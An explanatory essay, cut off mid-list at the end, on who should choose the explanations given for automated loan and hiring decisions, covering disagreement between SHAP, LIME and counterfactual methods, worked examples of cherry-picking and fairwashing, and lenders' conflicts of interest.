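# Who should choose the explanations given for automated decisions: companies, governments or the people affected

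## Explanations of automated decisions and the three proposals for who chooses them

When a bank's scoring model turns down a loan application, the bank can often give more than one true explanation. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, imagine a bank that lends mostly to one demographic group without good reason. The bank could tell a refused applicant either that they would have got the loan if they belonged to the favoured group, or that they would have got it with double the income. Both explanations are accurate in the sense that either change would make the model approve the loan. The first gives the applicant grounds for a discrimination complaint, while an applicant who hears only the second will probably try to earn more.

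Employers, universities and courts also use models of this sort to help decide on job applications, student places and bail. Researchers in explainable AI develop methods for explaining what the models do, and both American and European law require organisations to tell people something about how they reached certain automated decisions. Somebody still has to pick which accurate explanation the applicant sees, and the dispute is over whether that should be the company, the government or the people affected.

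A real lender's model may not use demographic group as an input, but other records can stand in for it. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that the rent and employment records lenders use can act as proxies for unfair lending, as the payments news site PYMNTS reported in *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A denial letter that cites an applicant's rental history could then be accurate but omit the fact the applicant would most want to know, that this history stood in for demographic group.

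### Who explains, and to whom

The explanation provider is the organisation that produces and hands over an explanation, and the explanation recipient is whoever asks for it. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (Greene, Martens and colleagues, 2023) defines both terms in roughly this way. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) uses the term decision subject for the person the decision is about. A refused borrower who writes to the bank is both the decision subject and the recipient. If an outside examiner asks on the borrower's behalf, the examiner is the recipient and the borrower remains the decision subject.

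The provider is usually the organisation that made the decision, but it does not have to own the model. A bank might buy its scores from another firm and still write its own refusal letters. Goethals and colleagues concentrate on the stage after the model has run, because a provider that cannot change the model or its data can still choose how to explain the result.

### Models people can read, and models that need explaining

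Some models are simple enough to need no separate explanation. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) gives the example of a small points card for predicting credit-card default. Heavy use of available credit earns 5 points, a short time in employment 3, and low age 1. Anyone with 6 points or more counts as risky. An applicant who has heavy credit use and a short employment record but is not young scores 8, and so counts as risky.

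The applicant can use the card to check the sum and to see that fixing either problem would have been enough, since lower credit use would leave 3 points and longer employment would leave 5. Even this small model supports two true statements about what would have changed the outcome, but the applicant can find both without relying on the bank to mention them.

Many lenders prefer models that nobody can read in this way, often called black boxes, usually for their accuracy. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) compared several models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. The comparison used AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as a points card does, reached 0.734, while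 a neural network reached 0.792.

That is a real gap, but one lender's data can't settle whether complex models are more accurate than readable ones, and the logistic regression is about the simplest readable model there is. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* (2021) lists newer designs that are both readable and highly accurate, and cites leading scholars who doubt that black boxes have any advantage on the tabular data most lenders use. Lenders are adopting complex models anyway. Affirm, which finances purchases at online checkouts, now assesses borrowers with a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The new model approves some people whom Affirm's older models declined, including people with no FICO score, according to the PYMNTS article *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026).

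Readable models also have limits. Lumadjeng and colleagues trained one to predict loan default and got a single equation with 42 inputs. The whole equation is visible, but hardly anyone would want to read it. They cut it down to a rule with seven inputs, which meant deciding what to leave out. When a readable model grows long, someone therefore still has to make some of the choices about how to explain it, though an applicant or examiner who has the full equation can see what the short version omits.

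### Attributions and counterfactuals

To explain a black box's output, the provider needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output without simplifying the model. Two kinds of method matter most for refused borrowers, and they are used to answer different questions.

A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to the output. The refused borrower might be told that their low income counted most against them. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented LIME, one of the two best-known methods. LIME makes many small changes to the applicant's data, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simpler model that approximates the original for data close to the applicant's. The simpler model's weights are the explanation.

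The other is SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. In the loan case, the result to divide is the gap between the applicant's score and the scores of a comparison group, known as the reference population. The method starts from the comparison records, switches in the applicant's values one at a time (income, then debts, then payment history and so on), and measures how far the score moves at each step. Because these changes depend on the order, each input's share is the average change it causes over all possible orders.

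A counterfactual explanation names changes to the inputs that would have altered the decision. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a lender tells a refused applicant who earns £30,000 a year that an income of £45,000 would have been enough to get the loan. To find such an explanation, a method takes the applicant's record *x*, which the model refuses, and searches for the closest record *x′* that the model approves. The explanation is the difference between the two. Closeness can be measured in more than one way, so someone has to decide, for example, whether £15,000 more income is a bigger change than two more years in a job.

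Wachter and colleagues favoured counterfactuals because they let a company explain a decision without publishing its model. They wanted explanations to help the person affected understand the decision, give them grounds for contesting it, and show them what to change next time. A single explanation may do one of these well and another badly. The sentence about income, for example, is useful to someone planning to reapply but close to useless to someone who suspects discrimination.

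Greene and colleagues distinguish attributions, which explain a model's score, from counterfactuals, which explain its decision. In their example, a model rejects a job applicant who would have got an interview if the CV had listed the programming language Python. Yet Python ranks below other features in the SHAP explanation for the same applicant. Changing those higher-ranked features might not have produced an interview, so an applicant who worked down the ranking from the top could waste a lot of effort.

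Actual letters can blur the distinction between attributions and counterfactuals. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a refusal letter written by a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The letter gives the applicant's estimated risk as 70%, against a limit of 25%, and names the length of the loan as the strongest factor, at 48 months compared with an average of around 18 for approved applicants. It then advises asking for a much shorter loan. The letter is an attribution, because it never states that an 18-month loan would have passed, but its advice reads like a counterfactual, and a borrower could easily mistake it for a promise of approval.

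Different explanation methods, and different settings of one method, often give different reasons for the same refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found that the main reason for refusing one simulated applicant switched from missed payments to card debt when they changed which approved applicants they compared that person with. This lets a provider pass over the explanation that its own ranking puts first, which Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) call cherry-picking in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*.

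### When provider and recipient want different things

Having many accurate explanations to choose from is sometimes good. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative contexts, where everyone involved wants the same result, from adversarial contexts, where the provider and recipient of the explanation have opposing interests.

Debugging is the clear cooperative case, because nobody involved gains from hiding the fault. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a developer who uses an explanation of a wrong prediction to check whether the model relied on an irrelevant feature. If two methods give different explanations, the developer can investigate both.

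A loan refusal is clearly an adversarial case, at least when the applicant wants to contest it, because the bank knows that the applicant may use the explanation as evidence against it. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the bank has no incentive to offer real insight into its model and good reason to give an explanation nobody can dispute. It can do this without lying, by choosing which explanation to give. Companies stand to gain much more from that choice than avoiding lawsuits.

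Medicine is harder to classify, and Bordt and colleagues call diagnosis cooperative only "to a degree". Their example is a company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer and works closely with the doctors who use it. A shorter article for general readers (Raidl, Bordt and colleagues, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*) puts programmer, doctor and patient on the same side, since all three want the cancer found early and the diagnosis backed by plausible reasons. Goethals and colleagues see more conflict. A hospital may earn more from an expensive treatment, an insurer may prefer a cheap one, and a manufacturer whose device failed during surgery would prefer an explanation blaming the surgeon.

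These descriptions are compatible. A hospital and a patient can want the same thing on the day of the diagnosis and opposite things a month later, when the patient asks why the model missed a tumour. A bank's analysts can use post-hoc methods cooperatively on the same model whose refusals its customers dispute. It makes more sense to ask what each party wants from a particular explanation than to label whole industries.

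Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for the law's purposes in adversarial contexts. They advise an examiner with access to the model to test it directly and ignore the provider's explanations. They argue that if society will not allow a company any discretion, the only remedy is to forbid black-box models and use readable or otherwise constrained ones. However, they say they know of no research on how well readable models work when the parties are opponents.

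### The 2023 proposal

Goethals and colleagues also support using readable models for some high-stakes decisions, but most of their proposal keeps post-hoc explanations and changes who selects them. They wrote in 2023 that this selection was "completely unregulated". That was a reasonable description of explanation methods in general, but too sweeping for American credit, where lenders already had to give refused applicants their principal reasons. Even so, this duty leaves lenders to decide much of how they identify those reasons.

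They argue that when interests clash, providers should not be the only ones to create and choose explanations. They doubt that an unregulated company has the authority to withhold explanations, even when it does so for the good of society, say because those explanations would reinforce a stereotype. By authority they mean a right to decide rather than skill, so a bank may know its model better than anyone and still have no right to make that choice for its customers.

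They want governments and policymakers, rather than the company, to agree on a framework for which explanation method to use in which situation, since no method is likely to be best everywhere. They want the agreement reached democratically, with the people affected able to voice their opinion. They appeal to the principle of affected interests, which holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. Independent auditors would check the results. Until the standards exist, they want regulation to force providers to disclose their methods and settings, which would at least make it harder to keep switching them.

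The proposal combines a government standard with participation by the people affected, but either can exist without the other. A financial regulator could write a standard without involving borrowers and impose it on every lender. A bank could also show each refused applicant several explanations and let the applicant pick the useful one, with no government standard at all. Asking people for their opinions also doesn't give them the power to decide, because a regulator can hold a public consultation, read every reply and then do what it had planned to do.

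The three proposals would affect a refused borrower differently. If the provider chooses, the bank selects the explanation method, its settings and the sentence that goes into the letter. If the government chooses, a regulator prescribes some or all of this for every lender. If the affected people choose, borrowers decide, either individually about their own letters or together about a common rule.

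## Why one decision has many accurate explanations, and what cherry-picking is

When explanations of the same decision conflict, researchers call it the disagreement problem. The name comes from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), which studied attributions, but counterfactuals also conflict.

"Accurate" means something different for these two kinds of explanation. A counterfactual is accurate if the model approves the changed application, which anyone who can run the model can check. For an attribution, the most anyone can check is that the provider calculated it correctly, and each method defines an input's contribution differently. A refused borrower can therefore have many accurate explanations of both kinds.

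### Four choices that change the explanation

Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that affect an explanation: the method, the method's settings, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary, and the reference data. The decision boundary is the line between the applications a model approves and the ones it refuses.

To show how the choice of method affects an explanation, Bordt and colleagues trained a model on American census data from 1994 to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, then explained one prediction about one person with four attribution methods. SHAP gave a large share to the person's age, while DiCE, which derives its attributions from counterfactuals, ranked capital gains highest. Bordt and colleagues accept that the methods measure different things and so shouldn't be expected to match. They argue that this matters because a provider may use any of them.

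The same method can give different explanations under different settings. A LIME explanation depends on how many altered records the method generates and how much more weight it gives to the ones close to the applicant. A counterfactual depends on how the provider measures closeness. Some methods also involve chance, so two runs with the same model, data and settings can give different results. Goethals and colleagues point out that a provider could rerun such a method until it returns a convenient explanation.

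Researchers have narrowed the choice of explanations somewhat by working out principled ways to choose some of LIME's settings, and tests that rule out methods whose explanations barely depend on the model. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge both, but think a large and growing number of reasonable options remain.

Using one ordinary black-box model, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in German Credit, a standard research dataset that describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features. A count this high is plausible because 20 features can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and changing any of these might be enough to get the loan. Some of the counterfactuals may differ only in amount, such as an extra €5,000 of income or an extra €6,000, but a bank needs only one that suits it.

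The decision boundary matters because two models can make nearly the same decisions but have different boundaries. Bordt and colleagues trained a gradient-boosted tree (which adds up many small decision trees) and a logistic regression on German Credit, and the two were about equally accurate, at 76% and 74%. The researchers then took a typical applicant whom both models treated the same way and generated counterfactuals that worked for the tree. Fewer than half of these also worked for the logistic regression. They did not test the logistic regression's counterfactuals on the tree.

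Attributions are sensitive to the boundary too. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could still look quite different, even for a patient for whom both models made the same prediction. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same type of classifier that was trained on random labels and had learned nothing useful.

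One decision can have many accurate explanations partly because many explanation methods run the model on artificial records that don't resemble any real person. Two models that agree about real people can behave very differently on these records. A provider can exploit this by changing how the model treats unrealistic records without changing its decisions about real applicants.

A bank can hide the reason for a single refusal more easily by choosing the explanation method than by choosing the model's decision boundary, because it has to settle on a model before the person applies. But a bank comparing several equally accurate models could pick the one whose explanations look most harmless, and it would be hard for anyone to call that model the wrong choice.

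### The reference population, worked by hand

The effect of the reference population is easiest to see in a score that just adds up weighted inputs. For a score like this, SHAP reduces to a short formula:

contribution of a feature = its weight × (the applicant's value − the reference population's average)

When a score is linear, the order in which SHAP switches in the applicant's values doesn't matter, because changing income from the average to the applicant's level shifts the score by the same amount whatever the other inputs are.

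In an invented example, a bank's model scores applicants as 2 × income (in thousands) + 3 × years employed. An applicant who earns 30,000 and has worked for 2 years scores 66, which is too low. The bank compares the applicant with two reference populations.

| Reference population's averages | Its average score | Contribution of income | Contribution of years employed | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
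| Income 40, employed 4 years | 92 | 2 × (30 − 40) = −20 | 3 × (2 − 4) = −6 | −26 |
| Income 31, employed 7 years | 83 | 2 × (30 − 31) = −2 | 3 × (2 − 7) = −15 | −17 |

The applicant's main problem is low income when compared with the better-paid population, and a short time in work when compared with the longer-serving one. The model, the applicant and the refusal are the same in both rows, and the contributions in each row add up to the gap they are supposed to explain. The better-paid population could be all of the bank's approved customers, and the other could be approved customers from the applicant's own, poorer region. A bank could defend either comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated applicant, whose main reason switched from missed payments to card debt, is a more realistic case of the same effect. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one row over the other, though American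 credit rules do address which comparison groups lenders can use.

The formula also shows how an explanation can hide a sensitive feature. Suppose a model gives weight to gender and the bank compares a refused woman only with other women. Her value for gender equals the average, so gender contributes exactly zero, however heavily the model weights it. Bordt and colleagues built a similar toy example, with two groups that they suggest thinking of as men and women. When they compared a member of one group with that group alone, almost the whole attribution fell on one feature, but when they compared the same person with everyone, almost all of it moved to the other feature.

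### How often explanations disagree

To illustrate the problem, Goethals and colleagues ran ten counterfactual algorithms on one refused applicant from the Australian Credit dataset, which has 14 features. GeCo found no explanation. SEDC changed only the applicant's bank account entry, and DiCE changed only their other investments. A version of NICE changed residence time, job status, employment time and savings.

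They conclude that a provider could get any feature into the explanation by switching algorithms. That is true, but in their table some features, such as the applicant's sex, change only in the explanation from an algorithm called WIT, which changed all 14 features at once. An explanation that changes every feature hardly draws attention to sex. The example is much better evidence that a provider can leave a feature out.

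One applicant's result could be a fluke. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) ran a far larger test in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, using ten counterfactual algorithms and two other explanation methods on 40 datasets. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each dataset and explained 200 predictions per model, producing 192,000 explanations. For each prediction, they calculated the share of features a provider could exclude from the explanation by choosing the right algorithm, and the share it could include.

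Using only the counterfactual algorithms, a provider could keep 99.6% of features out of explanations on average, and 100% on both the German and the Australian credit data. Getting a chosen feature into explanations was harder, and worked for 62% of features with the random forest and 63% with the neural network.

The 99.6% figure is high partly because counterfactuals are short, so any one of them leaves out most features. The version of NICE that aims for the fewest changes altered about 15% of features on average, so it left out around 85% without any switching. Many of those will be features the model barely uses, and leaving them out does no harm. But a share of nearly 100% has to include nearly all the features the model relied on heavily. The researchers also measured one feature at a time. A bank might find it harder to hide sex and marital status together, but the study did not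 test that.

The type of algorithm affected these results a lot, while the type of model made almost no difference. Algorithms that try to produce realistic people tend to change more features than algorithms that look for the smallest change. Together, the algorithms that aim for realism let a provider include 58% to 59% of features, compared with 36% to 37% for the others.

For attributions, the main evidence comes from Krishna and colleagues. They compared six methods on several datasets, including German Credit and COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants and a score for their risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally worse on German Credit,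 probably because it has 20 features to rank and COMPAS has only seven.

Brughmans and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals may disagree even more than attributions do, citing a result in the earlier study where the methods agreed completely about which seven features mattered most. If that result comes from the COMPAS data, it means very little, because that data has only seven features and any two methods must name the same top seven.

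### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods, at three American companies in technology and finance, about what they do when explanations conflict. Of these, 21 said they had often run into such conflicts. One recalled a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

In an online study, another 25 people looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. When they thought a pair disagreed, they chose a version of SHAP 67% of the times it was offered and the rival method Gradient × Input 7% of the times it was offered. Some preferred a method for its theory or because its paper was newer. Others said they mainly used LIME and SHAP for data in tables, or chose whichever explanation matched their intuition.

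The intuition test is the most worrying of these. If a lending model relies on something nobody expected it to use, an explanation that reveals this will look wrong, and a sensible analyst may reject it.

Fourteen of the participants said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven settled them with personal rules of thumb, such as how easy a method was to use or how well documented the software was. Five had no way to settle them. Only two proposed measuring something, such as how faithfully each explanation matched the model's behaviour. The paper reports that 86% of participants used ad hoc rules or were unsure what to do, which is 12 of these 14 people. The sample is far too small to describe the whole profession, but it shows that the choice can be arbitrary even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

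*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control the amount of disagreement between explanation methods while they train the model. If two methods give nearly the same answer, a provider gains little by switching between them. However, the company training the model would still decide how much agreement to aim for and between which methods. Two methods can also agree but both leave out what an applicant most wants to know.

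### Whether one explanation is the correct one

Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no "true internal reason" for a decision, so even an expert with full access could not find one. They compare this to sorting data into clusters, where it makes little sense to ask which of two reasonable groupings is more correct.

The obvious reply comes from the mathematics behind SHAP. The economist Lloyd Shapley showed that only one way of dividing a joint result among players meets a short list of conditions. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, list four of them. In the loan case they amount to this:

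- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the whole gap between the applicant's score and the average score.
- Symmetry: two inputs that always make the same difference get equal contributions.
- Dummy: an input that never makes any difference gets zero.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two smaller scores, each input's contribution is the sum of its contributions to those two.

These all sound reasonable, and together they leave only one formula. For a model with *n* inputs, the contribution of input *j* is

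φ(*j*) = the sum, over every set *S* of the other inputs, of [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the expected score when only those inputs are known about the applicant. The last bracket is the change in the expected score when input *j* is added. The fraction in front averages this change over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. A bank that accepts the four conditions seems to have no remaining choice that it could abuse.

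Shapley's result applies to a game whose payoffs, *v*, are already known, but a scoring model only scores complete applications. Someone has to decide what to assume about the missing inputs. One option is to fill them in at random from the reference population, ignoring what is already known about the applicant. Another is to fill them in from people who share the applicant's known values. Popoola and Sheppard define SHAP the second way, but the short formula for linear scores assumes the first.

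In another invented example, a model calculates a score as 2 × income (in thousands) and ignores postcode. Half the population lives in the north and earns 40, and the other half lives in the south and earns 30. The applicant lives in the south and earns 30, so their score is 60 against an average of 70, a gap of −10.

With random filling-in, knowing the postcode changes nothing, so income gets −10 and postcode gets 0. Under the other option, knowing that the applicant lives in the south is enough to work out that they earn 30, so the expected score drops from 70 to 60 before income is considered. Whichever input comes first accounts for the whole drop, and the second adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, income and postcode each get −5.

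Both answers meet all four conditions, and both contain something true, since the model doesn't use postcode but postcode predicts the outcome perfectly. Someone who suspects the bank of disadvantaging a neighbourhood would want the answer that mentions postcode, and the bank would surely prefer the other one.

Bordt and colleagues treat this reply only briefly. They note that there are many ways to turn Shapley values into explanations, and that one could see the two options as settings of one method or as two methods. But they are right about uniqueness. The conditions don't help decide which counterfactual to give, and they produce a single answer only after someone has chosen the model, the reference population and how to treat missing inputs.

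Still, once those choices are fixed, there is one correct SHAP explanation, and a provider that reports a different one has made a mistake or is lying. Because no explanation is uniquely correct until they are fixed, a convention has to settle them, and whoever sets the convention has a good deal of power over what borrowers hear.

### What counts as cherry-picking

If a decision has no uniquely correct explanation, it isn't obvious what a dishonest choice of explanation would be. In January 2026, Hinns and colleagues gave a formal definition of cherry-picking for counterfactual explanations, in which they judge the provider by its own procedure.

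The full procedure is called the explanation specification. It includes the models and explanation methods under consideration, and running every method on every model for one applicant gives the candidate explanations. It also includes a utility function, which scores how good each candidate is. The candidates are ranked by score, with a fixed rule to break ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if it is not ranked first.

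In their example, the model refuses an applicant who is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Five candidate explanations each describe a version of her that the model would approve. Under the bank's rule, an explanation should change as few features as possible. In the table below, letters replace the original labels, and the two columns on the right are for a different rule, discussed shortly.

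| Candidate | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Rank by fewest changes | Distance | Rank by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1 | 1.044 | 2 |
| B | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 4 |
| C | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.025 | 1 |
| D | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 4 | 1.470 | 3 |
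| E | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 5 | 1.803 | 5 |

Candidate A wins under the bank's rule. It tells the applicant that she would have got the loan as a man with €3,000 more income. The bank would rather not mention gender, which leaves B and C. Both are accurate, but returning either one is cherry-picking, because A ranks higher. (Hinns and colleagues have the bank return D, which must be a slip, since D changes gender too.)

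B, C and D all change three features, and only the order of their labels separates them. Choosing between tied candidates isn't cherry-picking in itself, but a rule that produces many ties is weak and gives the provider a lot of freedom to choose.

### Choosing the rule afterwards

The bank can get the result it wants without breaking its own rule if it looks at the five candidates, decides that it wants C, and only then announces a rule that selects C.

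Hinns and colleagues show that using straight-line distance would make candidate C the closest to the applicant. Income and age are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the six records (the applicant and the five candidates), and a change of gender or job type counts as 1. Candidate C differs from the applicant by 0.1 in income, 1 in job type and 0.2 in age, so its distance is √(0.01 + 1 + 0.04), or about 1.025. Candidate A differs by 0.3 in income and 1 in gender, so its distance is √(0.09 + 1), or about 1.044. With C now closest, the bank can say that it followed its stated rule.

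The rule doesn't look suspicious, because distance is a standard measure and, unlike counting changes, produces no ties here. Hinns and colleagues use the term "omittance" for this trick, in which the provider discloses something that looks reasonable but leaves out part of its real specification. An auditor sees only the stated rule, so the omission is very hard to detect.

C's lead over A is also tiny, and it depends on which other candidates are on the list. If B and E were missing, the ages would run only from 30 to 32, and one extra year would count as 0.5 instead of 0.2. C's distance would rise to about 1.12 and A would win again. So a bank that had committed to the distance rule could still affect the result by adding or dropping candidates it never meant to use.

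The honest bank differs from the dishonest one here in the order of events. A rule binds the bank only if the rule, the list of models and methods, and the way of scaling the features were all set before anyone saw the candidate explanations.

The definition does not handle one borderline case well. Suppose a bank has always had a written policy of never returning a counterfactual that changes gender, and otherwise prefers the fewest changes. For this applicant it would return B, on the tie-break. This is not cherry-picking, because B is top of the bank's actual ranking, yet the applicant learns no more about the role of gender than she would from a bank that cherry-picked B. Hinns and colleagues assume that the specification is sound and do not address its fairness, so their definition can be used to detect when a provider departs from its own rule, but not to judge whether the rule is a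 good one.

### Fairwashing, fabrication and honest tailoring

Fairwashing means giving people the false impression that a company's model is fair, a definition Goethals and colleagues take from a 2019 paper by Aïvodji and colleagues. The term refers to the explanation's purpose, while cherry-picking refers to how the provider selected it. The bank that uses C to hide A may be doing both.

Cherry-picking and fairwashing can each happen without the other. A bank might cherry-pick an explanation to steer the applicant towards one of its savings accounts rather than to look fair. A company can also fairwash without selecting among counterfactuals. Hinns and colleagues describe research in which a simple model closely imitates a black box but looks fairer than the black box is, so the company can present the simple model as an explanation.

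A harder case is a bank that believes its model is fair. Suppose its tests show that the model approves men and women at the same rate, so the bank regards A as a misleading oddity and sends C to avoid a pointless complaint. The bank isn't trying to deceive anyone about the model as a whole. But a model can approve men and women at the same rate and still treat particular women unfairly, and this applicant never sees the one piece of evidence that might have led her to ask whether it did. If the model did treat her unfairly, the bank's choice affects her in the same way as deliberate fairwashing.

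Fabrication is simpler, because the explanation is false. The bank would be fabricating if it told the applicant that a permanent job alone would have been enough, when the model would still have rejected her. Anyone who could run the model on the changed application would discover that the explanation was false. Goethals and colleagues concentrate on providers who stay technically correct, and treat fabrication as a further step that some providers might take.

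Padding is the borderline case here. Greene and colleagues call an explanation spam if it contains unnecessary features. In the Australian Credit example, an algorithm called CBR changed both the applicant's residence time and their bank account entry, but SEDC had got the loan approved with the same change to the bank account entry alone. The applicant would have got the loan with both changes, but most people would wrongly take that to mean that both were necessary. An algorithm can produce padding by accident, as CBR presumably did, but a provider that knowingly leaves in an unnecessary feature is very close to lying.

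Choosing one explanation over another can be innocent. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) argues that an explanation produces understanding only if it is relevant to the people receiving it and fits what they already know. Wachter and colleagues thought that the counterfactual with the smallest change would not always be the most helpful, and that several different counterfactuals might serve a person better. Goethals and colleagues do not treat honest mistakes, such as a provider misjudging what the user wanted to know, as manipulation.

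Honest tailoring can produce the same letter as cherry-picking. A loan officer who sees all five candidates and wants to help the applicant get approved next year would not choose A, because it would require her to be a man. The officer would choose C, which would require her to find a permanent job and earn €1,000 more, because she might manage that. A bank worried about a discrimination claim would also send C, but to protect itself. If the bank's rule was to change the fewest features, both have cherry-picked under the formal definition.

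She can't tell from the letter alone which of these happened. A better test is whether the provider will also disclose the explanation it left out. The kind officer would lose nothing by sending A as well, with a note that C is more practical, but the bank with something to hide would risk exposing it.

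## What companies gain by choosing, and what they have done

A refused applicant may not be able to tell why the bank chose one accurate explanation over another, but can still ask whether the bank stood to gain from the choice. A conflict of interest exists when the person making a judgement would benefit from a particular outcome. Nobody has to prove bad faith to establish a conflict, because the risk to the judgement exists either way. A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear a case against it, even if the judge is honest.

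*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) compares lenders with lawyers. People give lawyers private information and leave important decisions to them, but lawyers must act in the client's interest. Lenders have no such duty when they decide which facts to tell an applicant. A bank's interests can therefore affect the explanation, even if nobody at the bank plans it. If a bank's analyst chooses an explanation by intuition, as some people in Krishna and colleagues' study did, the one that makes the bank look reasonable may well be the one that feels right.

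### Avoiding liability and blame

The most obvious gain is fewer discrimination claims, and it takes very little effort. Goethals and colleagues point out that DiCE, a counterfactual algorithm, lets its user list the features that an explanation may change. If a bank leaves sex and age off the list, no applicant will be told that a different sex or age would have got them the loan, even if the model relies heavily on either.

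An honest bank might do the same, since applicants can't act on advice to change their sex. But Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations built around the easiest changes can hide that a decision depended largely on race, and can persuade people that they controlled the outcome when they didn't.

A company can also use an explanation to shift blame. When many people and components contribute to an accident, it can be explained accurately in several ways, each placing the blame on a different party. Suppose a driverless car hits a van that pulled out without signalling. The car might have stopped in time if the van's driver had signalled, or if the manufacturer had fitted a better sensor. The manufacturer would much rather publish the first explanation. Goethals and colleagues note that this choice leaves the sensor flaw unfixed, so it may do the most harm to future passengers, who never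 asked for an explanation.

### Discouraging unwanted applicants

A company can use explanations to treat people unequally even when its model treats them equally. Goethals and colleagues imagine a lender that suggests small, practical changes to the applicants it prefers, such as asking for a slightly smaller loan, and tells the others to raise their income by a large amount or change their age. All of this advice can be accurate, but the preferred applicants make the small change and reapply, while many of the others give up. An auditor who tested only the model's decisions would miss this discrimination, because it occurs in the explanations.

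It is less clear why a lender would want to do this. If the model predicts that someone would be a good borrower after a small change, the lender loses a good customer by discouraging them. The motive is stronger when a company cares about something its model leaves out. Goethals and colleagues give the example of an employer that would rather not hire older people or people with certain health conditions. If its hiring model doesn't screen them out, the employer might still keep them out by giving them unhelpful explanations.

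Applicants can also get useless advice because the provider knows too little about them. Barocas and colleagues describe someone whose lender tells her to earn more and owe less, but doesn't mention that the model also counts how long she has been in her job. She moves to a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment, and the lender may refuse her again. The lender could not have known that she would raise her income by changing employers, but she can't tell its advice from deliberate discouragement.

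Goethals and colleagues also consider providers that explain a model to the public to promote a belief. Their example is an organisation that wants stricter immigration rules and has a model that predicts how well immigrants will integrate. The organisation could publicise the weight the model gives to language skills and employment, and say little about the weight it gives to government support. A platform might also show each group of users the explanation that fits what they already believe, to keep them on the site. These gains are the most speculative, and they have little to do with refused borrowers.

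### Choosing the interest rate

Even lenders with nothing to hide have a profit motive for choosing the explanation. A lender sets an interest rate as well as approving or refusing a loan, though most research on counterfactuals treats the decision as a yes or a no. Barocas and colleagues point out that a counterfactual for a loan therefore has to lead to a loan at a particular rate, and the lender can decide which rate.

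In an invented example, an applicant earns $30,000 and owes $12,000. The lender would approve her at 19% interest if she earned $34,000, or at 8% if she cut her debts to $4,000 on her present income. If she borrows $10,000 and repays it all after a year, the interest is $1,900 at the higher rate and $800 at the lower one. The lender can truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with $4,000 more income. She may never learn that the extra income would get her only the 19% loan, or that she could get a cheaper one by reducing her debts.

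The lender's extra profit would be smaller than the $1,100 difference, because borrowers with more debt default more often and the higher rate partly covers that risk. In some cases the cheaper loan might even be more profitable. But the lender, unlike the applicant, can work out which loan earns it more.

Barocas and colleagues describe three ways a lender might choose the rate. It could ask the applicant what rate she wants, choose the rate it thinks is right for her, or choose the rate that makes it the most money. They present the last as a possibility and don't report a lender that did it.

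A lender could also steer people towards expensive loans by accident. Counterfactual methods usually search for the smallest change that gets an approval, and lenders tend to set lower requirements for borrowers who will pay a higher rate. A method that treats all approvals as equally good will therefore tend to find the expensive loan first. A lender that installed the standard software would get this result and have little financial reason to notice.

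### Selling advertisements beside explanations

Greene and colleagues proposed a more direct way to make money from explanations. Someone who has just learned why a company rejected them is likely to want to fix the problem, and other companies would pay to reach that person at that moment. The scheme would work like online advertising:

1. A person applies for a loan, a job or a university place, and the organisation's model rejects them.
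2. The organisation picks an explanation and sends it to an "explanation platform".
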